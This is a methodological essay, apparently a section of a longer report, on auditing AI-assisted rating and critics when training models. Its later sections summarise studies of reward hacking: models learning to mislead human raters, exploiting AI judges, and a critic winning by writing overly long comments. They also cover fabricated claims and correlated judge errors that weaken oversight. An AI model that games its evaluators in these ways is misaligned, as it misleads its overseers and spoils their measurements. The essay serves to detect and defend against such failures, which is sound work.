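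One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses simulated scores for an AI tool that gives feedback on practice interviews. A new version of the tool writes more plainly and is 1.5 points better out of 25, but its feedback is shorter, and the automated judge gives higher scores to longer feedback. Over 60 transcripts, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. After a person labels 15 items from each version, the corrected estimate puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The person's labels agree closely with the judge's (0.83 on a scale up to 1), so a developer who checked only agreement would trust the wrong result.

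A different problem arises when the two kinds of label never differ in the audit. The formula then gives a correction of zero with a margin of error of zero, which is absurd for a small sample. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each system, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

A developer who compares systems also needs a separate correction for each. Mozer shows that a single pooled correction leaves a bias equal to the difference between the groups' average errors, and that collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. Suppose systems A and B each produce half the outputs, and assisted raters mark 12% of each system's outputs. Unassisted raters would mark 1 point more of A's outputs and 5 points more of B's, perhaps because the critic misses more of B's errors. The pooled correction is 3 points, which puts both systems at 15%. Separate corrections put A at 13% and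 B at 17%. But each separate correction is estimated from only 200 audited items, so the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the developer would need a larger audit to be confident that B is worse.

### When the unassisted labels are worse

The 15% is an estimate of what unassisted raters would have marked, and their labels may be less accurate than the assisted ones. The *DeepFact* experts, for example, were much less accurate alone than with the verifier, so correcting toward their unassisted labels would probably have made the results worse. The margin of error would not have reflected this, because it covers only chance variation in which items were sampled.

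The 28 disagreements in the example show that someone erred on each of these outputs, but they don't show who. The most direct way to find out is to have a specialist judge the outputs without knowing which rater gave which label. The audit's coordinator can prepare these outputs the same way as the audit items.

The specialist shouldn't see the raters' reasons, even anonymized, before giving a verdict, because the reasons for an assisted label may repeat the critic's argument. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a positive result from the test under study can make people search the reference images harder for signs of disease. Similarly, a specialist who sees a complaint about an output will search it harder than one with no complaint, and so find more of the errors that the critic flagged.

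Specialists also make mistakes. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that unreliable expert readings make a test look less accurate than it is, and recommends measuring the unreliability by having several experts interpret the same cases. A developer can do this with a small share of the outputs.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Sending specialists only the disagreements saves money, but it assumes that two raters who agree are right. Medical laboratories did something similar in the 1990s, when new tests that amplify DNA began to detect infections such as chlamydia. The older reference method, growing the microbe in a culture, missed some infections. When a new test caught one of these, it counted as a false alarm and made the test look worse than it was. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the usual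 remedy, discrepant analysis. The laboratory ran further tests on samples that were positive on the new test and negative on the reference, and reclassified the patient as infected if these confirmed the new result.

An example in 2007 guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, shows what can go wrong. It compares a new test with an imperfect older one in 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease. The tests disagree on 9 people, and a perfectly accurate third test shows that the new test is right about 8 of them. A laboratory then corrects the older test's results and scores the new test again against the corrected results.

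| New test | Against the older test | After rechecking disagreements | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill people it detects (recall) | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Share of healthy people it clears (specificity) | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Rechecking the disagreements moved the recall figure further from the truth, although every recheck was correct. The two tests had agreed on 211 people but were wrong about 7 of them, including 6 ill people they had missed. Nobody rechecked those 7. The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the apparent agreement rises even if the laboratory settles each disagreement at random.

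Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that its estimates of specificity were usually less biased than those based on culture. The FDA's figures fit that claim, with estimated specificity 0.6 points from the truth instead of 2.2. But Hadgu (1999) rejected the claim in *Discrepant analysis*, using a published example in which the method substantially overstated both recall and specificity. Hadgu's deeper objection was that a new test should never help determine who is truly ill, as it does in discrepant analysis, where its result decides who gets another test.

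Other critics reached similar conclusions. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) calculated that the bias usually favors the new test, and McAdam's *Discrepant Analysis* (2000) used a hypothetical example to show that it can be large. The FDA now advises against the practice and knows of no valid way to estimate recall or specificity from the disagreements alone. Laboratories can still learn from rechecking the disagreements. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, for example, the researchers investigated them and reported the results, but left the accuracy figures unchanged.

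AI researchers repeat the mistake when they revise only the reference labels that a model disagrees with. The *DeepFact* experts reconsidered a claim only if the verifier disagreed with them, so the errors they shared with it remained and made the verifier look better than it was.

### Sampling the agreements too

The remedy is to have the specialist judge some of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to Meier in 1998 and shows how to calculate recall, specificity and their margins of error from this design, without assuming that the tests' errors are independent.

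Suppose the specialist in the example judges all 68 outputs that at least one rater marked, and a random quarter of the 332 that both accepted. Each error she finds in that quarter counts as four in the estimate.

| Raters who marked the output | Outputs | Judged by the specialist | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Only the unassisted rater | 20 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
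| Only the assisted rater | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Neither | 332 | 83 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 151 | 57 | 72 |

By this estimate, 18% of the outputs are faulty, more than either kind of rater reported. The assisted raters caught 43 of the 72 errors, or 60%. If the specialist had judged only the 28 disagreements, the developer would have counted 56 errors (14%) and concluded that assisted raters caught 84% of them.

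The disagreements alone are enough to show which labels are better. The assisted rater was right about 18 of the 28, so the assisted labels contain 8 fewer mistakes. But counting only disagreements gives 10 mistakes for the assisted labels and 18 for the unassisted, while the estimates that include the sampled agreements are 34 and 42. More accurate labels can also give a less accurate rate. Here the unassisted total of 15% is closer to 18% than the assisted total of 12%, because the unassisted raters' false alarms partly offset the errors they missed.

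The difference estimator also works with the specialist's verdicts. On the audited outputs, they give a rate 6 points higher than the assisted labels do, so the estimate for all 10,000 outputs is 18%. The margin of error is about 4.6 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from the quarter sample. Judging all 400 outputs would narrow the margin to 2.8 points but take 249 more specialist judgments, or about 200 hours at 50 minutes each. A much smaller sample is risky because if the specialist judged only 20 of the outputs that both raters had accepted, she would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no errors.

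False alarms from the specialist have a large effect in this group. If she wrongly reported errors in 3% of the sound outputs there, the estimated error rate would rise by more than 2 points. It is worth having a second specialist judge the five reported errors, mixed with some outputs in which the first found no error.

In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 medical papers, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) are cautious about these modified designs and call for more research on how much bias they remove. In the designs they describe, the test that settles disagreements is imperfect. The FDA requires both a sample of the agreements and a trustworthy reference for settling cases, so having another ordinary rater break ties would not be enough.

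### Incorporation bias

Some developers may prefer to show the specialist the critic's comments, since she might otherwise miss a real error. But if they then use her verdict to score the critic, incorporation bias will make the critic look better than it is. The FDA warns of the same bias in any reference standard that uses the result of the test under study.

Leaving the critic out can also cause errors. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the plan for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, explains that an expert panel deciding who has the disease may overstate the scans' accuracy if it sees them, but may get the diagnosis wrong if it doesn't. The trial's planners considered having the panel decide both before and after seeing the scans, but judged this impractical for a trial of that size.

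A smaller panel can collect verdicts both with and without AI assistance. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a study of ways to detect heart failure, has experts first decide without the information under test, then see the clinical features that the study's decision rule uses and say whether these influence their decision. A specialist who audits AI outputs could likewise record a verdict, read the critic's comments and record another. The developer would score the critic against the first verdict and use the second to decide what to do with the output. If the critic finds a real error that the specialist missed, its score against the first verdict will be too low, so the developer should publish the critic's scores against both verdicts.

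If nobody recorded an independent verdict, no calculation can recover one. *Dual-low spectral CT pulmonary angiography* uses a consensus reading of the scans under test as its reference. It reports blood clots in 53.7% of patients with the new scanning method and 38.7% with the old one, but acknowledges the resulting incorporation bias and makes no claim about which method was more accurate.

### Planted flaws and later outcomes

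A developer can plant flaws in some items to test the raters without needing a specialist's verdict on every item. The developer mixes these items into ordinary work, where raters can't tell them from the rest, and removes them before using the labels for anything else. With only 100 planted items among 10,000 outputs, raters would have little reason to search for them specifically.

If the planted flaws show how many errors raters catch, the developer can work backward from the share of outputs they mark:

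true error rate = (share marked − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate).

Suppose assisted raters catch 60 of 100 planted flaws and wrongly reject 1.5% of outputs that specialists have confirmed as sound. They mark 12% of ordinary outputs as flawed, so the error rate is (0.12 − 0.015) / (0.60 − 0.015), or about 18%. The catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the error rate ranges from roughly 15% to 22%.

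The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to catch as natural ones. If they are easier and raters catch 80% of them, the same formula gives an error rate of only 13%. A developer can reduce this risk by basing planted flaws on the kinds of error that specialists found in earlier audits, particularly those that both kinds of rater missed. Planted flaws also help detect changes over time. If raters caught 60% of one kind of planted flaw in spring and 40% in autumn, something has probably changed, even if neither figure applies to natural errors.

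Events sometimes reveal the right answer, as when a program crashes, a forecast fails, or a patient whom two readers cleared develops cancer. Such outcomes are usually independent of the critic, but they may arrive too late to help and often cover only some items. If a company runs only the programs that raters approved, it never learns whether the rejected ones would have worked. It could test a random sample of the rejected programs in a safe environment. Someone must also check every approved program in the audit subset with equal care, because starting with the critic's warnings would reintroduce the bias.

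### Estimating errors without a reference

A developer who has no specialists and no later outcomes can use latent-class models. A statistician treats the true answer as hidden and estimates the error rates that best explain how often several judges agree. The basic model assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

Two judges usually don't provide enough information to estimate label error. Their yes-or-no labels form four combinations, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of faulty outputs, plus each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Three judges give seven proportions and seven unknowns, which is generally enough to solve for the unknowns but leaves no spare proportion for testing the independence assumption.

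Two judges are enough to estimate the total number of errors if someone has already removed the false alarms. In the earlier example, the critic caught 60 errors, including 24 (60%) of the 40 that an unassisted rater found. If the critic's misses are independent of the rater's, it caught 60% of all errors, which puts the total at 60/0.6 = 100. The table repeats the calculation for judges who tend to miss the same errors.

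| Judges | Errors each finds | Found by both | Estimated total (true figure: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and unassisted rater, independent errors | 60 and 40 | 24 | 100 |
| The same, but some errors are hard for both | 60 and 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Critic and assisted rater | 60 and 62 | 54 | 69 |

This method works poorly with an assisted rater and the critic because the estimate misses a third of the errors. Replacing the assisted rater with a second AI model may not help much if the two models tend to miss the same errors.

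More elaborate models allow for dependence between judges, but the statistician has to choose its form. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted the data well but gave different accuracy figures. The FDA recommends reporting results from a range of models and assumptions. When judges tend to miss the same errors and someone has removed their false alarms, the basic estimate is too low, so a developer can treat it as a rough minimum number of errors.

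## Keeping a check as models outgrow unaided raters

The calculations so far describe one model, one critic and one group of raters at a single time, but training changes the model and its mix of errors. When a model learns from assisted labels, it loses reward for errors that raters catch, while answers with unnoticed errors are rewarded as good ones. Over time, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that both the critic and the rater overlook.

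### How training wears out a critic

In the earlier example, the critic flags 60 of 100 errors, and raters using it confirm 90% of the flagged errors and find 20% of the others. Unassisted raters find 40% of both kinds. Suppose each round of training halves the number of errors of the kinds the critic flags, since raters nearly always penalize them, and adds 10 errors of the kinds it misses, since those usually earn a reward. The critic and the raters don't change.

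| Per 1,000 outputs | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the critic flags | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Errors the critic misses | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| All errors | 100 | 80 | 75 | 78 |
| Critic's recall | 60% | 38% | 20% | 10% |
| Errors assisted raters find | 62 | 37 | 26 | 21 |
| Errors unassisted raters find | 40 | 32 | 30 | 31 |

A developer with only the assisted labels would see errors fall by two thirds, but the true number has fallen by less than a quarter and has started to rise again. The critic still catches the errors it can recognize as well as before, but the model has mostly stopped making those. After the second round, the critic's recall is below the break-even point of 29%, so raters would find more errors without it.

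I invented the rates of change. In real training only the first effect might occur, which would be good news because there would be fewer errors, though harder ones. In the second effect, a model learns to make more of the errors that earn a reward. This is a form of reward hacking, and researchers have looked for it in several experiments.

### Training against unassisted raters

The best-known of these experiments had no critic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval and did not measure correctness directly. Reward models fitted to human judgments scored the answers. Programs earned a reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.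 People then had three minutes per question and ten per program to judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely improved. They accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. With one of the two reward models for questions, their error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing because each question had two possible answers. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled in the same way.

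A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens this evidence considerably. It found that the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgments, and they accept that the general risk is real.

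So the original experiment doesn't show that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. It may still show what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, as it can't when neither the critic nor the rater can see an error. But even this reading is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information from the newer model again, its accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not appear.

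Other work shows a similar pattern with different measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also made unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. Against a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. The models also used false information more against the stubborn listener than against a neutral one. Raters who are harder to convince may therefore lead models to fabricate more, unless the raters can check the claims.

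### Critics in the training loop

AI judges allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can run thousands of judgments on problems with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a fixed AI judge, which never saw the right answer, accepted their solutions. With a medium-sized judge, the share of the smaller model's solutions to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

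A larger judge from the same model family was harder to fool. Its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%, while accuracy stayed at 33%. But by the end of training it accepted about half of the wrong solutions, up from about a fifth at the start. One of these added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge's mistakes explain that model's lack of progress. Rewarding correct answers made no detectable difference for the smaller model.

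Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, added a critic to this kind of loop. They trained one Google model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to argue that a given solution was wrong. A weaker, fixed judge read both sides. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it.

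Without the critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and the solver's accuracy declined after its peak. With the critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

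Unlike the critic in the table, this one kept training on the solver's newest errors, so its recall did not have to fall. But it also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its comments grew very long, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting comments to 150 words solved this but also prevented fuller explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will probably exploit its judge unless something restrains it. None of these runs included human raters, who might be more or less easily swayed than a small model.

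### Training the next critic on assisted labels

A second loop arises when developers train a new critic on labels from raters who already use one, because the first critic has influenced those labels. In the running example, assisted labels mark 90% of the errors that the first critic flags and 20% of those it misses. A new critic that predicts these labels will score the first group of errors at 90% and the second at 20%. At any threshold between those scores, it will flag exactly the errors that the first critic flagged.

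Unassisted labels mark 40% of each kind of error and 5% of sound outputs. A critic trained on them can still tell errors from sound outputs, and the labels don't teach it to neglect either kind of error. They may therefore produce a better critic than assisted labels do, even though they mark fewer errors overall.

The fault is easy to miss if the developer also tests the new critic on assisted labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers put the same errors into the training and test labels. The models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. Schroeder and colleagues call it poor practice to score a model on labels it has influenced, but expect this to become more common as companies ask people to approve machine suggestions.

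*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists annotators' reliance on AI among the feedback loops that can reinforce a model's biases. None of these works followed several generations of critics, so nobody knows how fast the drift would be. The critic may also influence raters' unassisted work, which would speed up the drift.

One remedy is to select critiques for training by their results. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. The method keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance. Where such checks aren't available, a developer can train the critic on planted flaws and on errors that specialists confirmed without seeing the critic's comments.

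### When a judge becomes a target

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, explain why a judge that has shaped a system can't also measure it. Deciding whether a passage is relevant is the same task as ranking passages by relevance. Anyone with access to the judge can therefore build it into a search system and get a nearly perfect score from that judge. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

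One team at TREC demonstrated this deliberately. It collected passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and submitted the result. The automatic judge UMBRELA ranked this system 5th, but human assessors ranked it 28th.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone used UMBRELA to re-sort their results. Among the top 60 systems, the rank correlation between UMBRELA and the human assessors fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning UMBRELA and the assessors ordered seven of the ten pairs of systems differently. The top-five figure is weaker evidence than the fall across 60 systems because it covers so few systems, and people had judged only 27 queries.

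Re-sorting improves the results by human standards, so developers may as well build the judge into their systems, but they shouldn't then use it to score those systems. Similarly, developers can train with a critic but need another way to measure the result, and they should keep at least one critic or judge out of training.

### Warning signs

One sign of the problem in an audit is that raters agree with the critic more often but don't catch more planted flaws. A better critic should raise both figures, so a rise in agreement alone suggests that raters are deferring more or that the model has learned to avoid the critic's objections.

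The planted flaws have to resemble the errors the current model makes. A set made at the start would give a catch rate of 62% in every column of the table, because neither the critic nor the raters changed. The developer should keep that set to detect changes in the raters, and add new flaws each round based on errors from the latest audit.

The other sign is a growing gap between assisted and unassisted labels on the audited items. In the table, assisted raters at first find 22 more errors than unassisted raters, but after three rounds they find 10 fewer. The earliest sign is therefore a shrinking lead for the assisted raters. The lead could also shrink because few of the errors the critic helps raters catch are left, so a specialist has to look at what the unassisted raters found.

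Audits detect such changes slowly. Suppose that in the 400-item audit described earlier, the gap grows from 3 points to 6, with disagreements on 9% of the items. A second audit of the same size would have about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant change. For an 80% chance, each audit would need about 1,350 items.

A second AI judge can provide faster and cheaper warnings between audits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, because a constant bias would inflate scores by about the same amount throughout. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the method would miss errors that both judges overlook.

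Averages can also hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026), which tested AI judges of robot behavior, reports that neither the judge's overall accuracy nor the robot's success rate showed whether the robot had learned to act on the wrong object. It recommends testing judges on such failures directly and tracking outcomes that don't depend on the reward.

### Responses to fix in advance

The developer should decide before training which audit results would trigger which responses, and who has the authority to order them. Otherwise people will be tempted to explain away a bad audit, especially when the assisted labels show steady progress.

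| Audit result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters catch the old planted flaws but miss new kinds that the critic doesn't flag | The model now makes errors that the critic can't recognize | Change the critic |
| Raters accept more of the critic's false complaints, or do worse than unassisted raters where its verdict is wrong | Over-reliance | Show less, such as evidence without a verdict |
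| Unassisted raters find at least as many confirmed errors as assisted raters | The critic's recall is near or below the break-even point | Withdraw the help and stop training on assisted labels |

Changing the critic doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The developer may have to return to a version from before the gap opened, so it is worth saving a copy of the model at every audit.

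Before anyone uses a new critic, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests checking that the critic is clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge tests the critic's claims. The researchers gave weaker AI judges a critic's comments on answers to programming and logic problems. This improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and both conditions held in those three pairs.

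In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and its comments didn't help and made the judge check less for itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and human raters may behave differently. But a developer can easily measure whether the critic beats unassisted raters and whether raters check what it writes. The developer needs to repeat these measurements, because raters who improve with practice may no longer benefit from a critic that once helped them.

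### When unassisted labels are close to chance

All of these responses assume that unassisted raters find some of the errors. On the hardest tasks, these raters may do little better than guess. Suppose a rater is right 52% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the rater's label raises the probability of the chosen answer only from 50% to 52%. The next table shows how many such raters it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time, assuming independent errors.

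| Accuracy of one rater | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 52% | about 1,700 |

Real raters share some errors. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.05, even an unlimited number of raters is equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, so no panel of raters who are each right 52% of the time would reach the target accuracy. If raters are right less than half the time, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate.

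Labels like these are also nearly useless for checking a critic. A critic that is right 90% of the time would agree with the 52%-accurate rater on 51.6% of the items, and one that is right 60% of the time would agree on 50.4%. Telling the two critics apart would take about 27,000 labels for each critic, compared with about 110 from a rater who is right 80% of the time. At 50 minutes per label, 27,000 labels would take over 22,000 hours.

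Correcting for the rater's known error rate doesn't help much. If the rater is right 53% of the time but the developer assumes 52%, the better critic's corrected accuracy comes out at 110%.

### Substitutes for unassisted raters

Raters who seem unable to do a task may only need more time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly fifteen minutes to read. The reference answers came from three to five readers without a time limit. A developer should try longer limits and better-qualified people before giving up on unassisted labels. But even specialists can do badly, as the *DeepFact* experts did when working alone, and fewer people will be more expert than the model as models improve.

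Critics from other developers are much cheaper, but they may miss the same errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. They used a measure, similar to kappa, of how much more two models agree, including on the same wrong answers, than their accuracy alone would explain. When they compared models of similar ability from different companies, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

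Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Such judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which is a problem when supervising a model that is about to surpass its judge.

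Newer models seem no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across all the frontier models tested, using a different company's model made almost no difference.

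Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges will all appear to err wherever the label is wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge truly errs on another 4%, independently. The judges would then appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Between a strong judge and a weak one, the same label mistakes would give a correlation of only about 0.09, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested the effect of wrong labels on a group of weaker judges, where it should be small. The strong models may therefore be more independent than they look, but showing this would require better reference labels.

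Human judgment still seems to add something that model judgment doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while the errors of two models correlated at 0.60. Unassisted people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items.

Later outcomes, such as a failed forecast, are still independent of the critic but may come too late. Some errors show up in outcomes only after they have caused harm. And if an outcome takes six months to appear and the developer updates the model every month, the evidence is about a model six versions old.

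A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't get a wrong proof accepted. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some cases, and a model can learn to pass those. Much of what raters judge, such as whether medical advice is prudent, can't be stated formally.

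Raters might also answer smaller questions about a task that is too hard to judge as a whole. This works only if the error shows up in at least one of the parts. Small mistakes also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps and raters judge each one correctly 95% of the time, they get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Raters also have to answer the parts themselves. In Shi and colleagues' divided tasks, the model filled in 96% of the parts on questions about cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Across all tasks, their accuracy on items that the model got wrong fell from 36% without help to 22% with it. Leaving the parts blank for raters to fill in would keep their answers independent, and having people choose the parts would reduce the risk that the model leaves out the important question, as happened with the gardening tutor.

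### Who should set the standard

Researchers disagree about what standard to use once unassisted raters fall behind. Some think it has to be assisted judgment. Jain and colleagues argue that people and AI have different strengths, so they should be able to supervise better together than alone, even when models surpass human experts. The near-chance calculations support this position, since a standard based on guesses can't detect anything.

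Assistance tends to remove the corrections that justify having a human rater. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, raters could choose from a list of candidate answers. On a test about dishonest models, when the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one. Shi and colleagues still consider combined judgment feasible, but say that assistance must make errors easier to detect and preserve people's corrections.

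Others would use separate AI judges instead of assisted people. Upadhyay and colleagues saw no clear benefit from adding human input to UMBRELA's labels, and Jain and colleagues' AI rater was more accurate than the average person. A developer can also keep an AI judge unchanged for years and rerun it on old outputs, which is impossible with people. But the judges may share errors with the model they supervise, and training can exploit those errors. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their critic had kept the judge reliable, but only because every problem had a known answer.

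Clarke and Dietz argue that an unassisted human reference is indispensable because search systems exist to serve people, so only people can say whether a result is useful. This is convincing when the question is what people want or need, because human judgment is then part of what the developer is trying to measure. It is much less convincing when the question is whether a proof is valid or a program is secure, because people can be wrong about these things.

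The choice therefore depends on what is being judged. For usefulness, unassisted people should remain the reference even if AI judges do most of the daily scoring. For factual questions that people can't answer alone, the reference has to come from proofs, outcomes or slow expert work on a small sample. Assisted raters and AI judges can then be compared on that sample, provided it includes errors from the current model.
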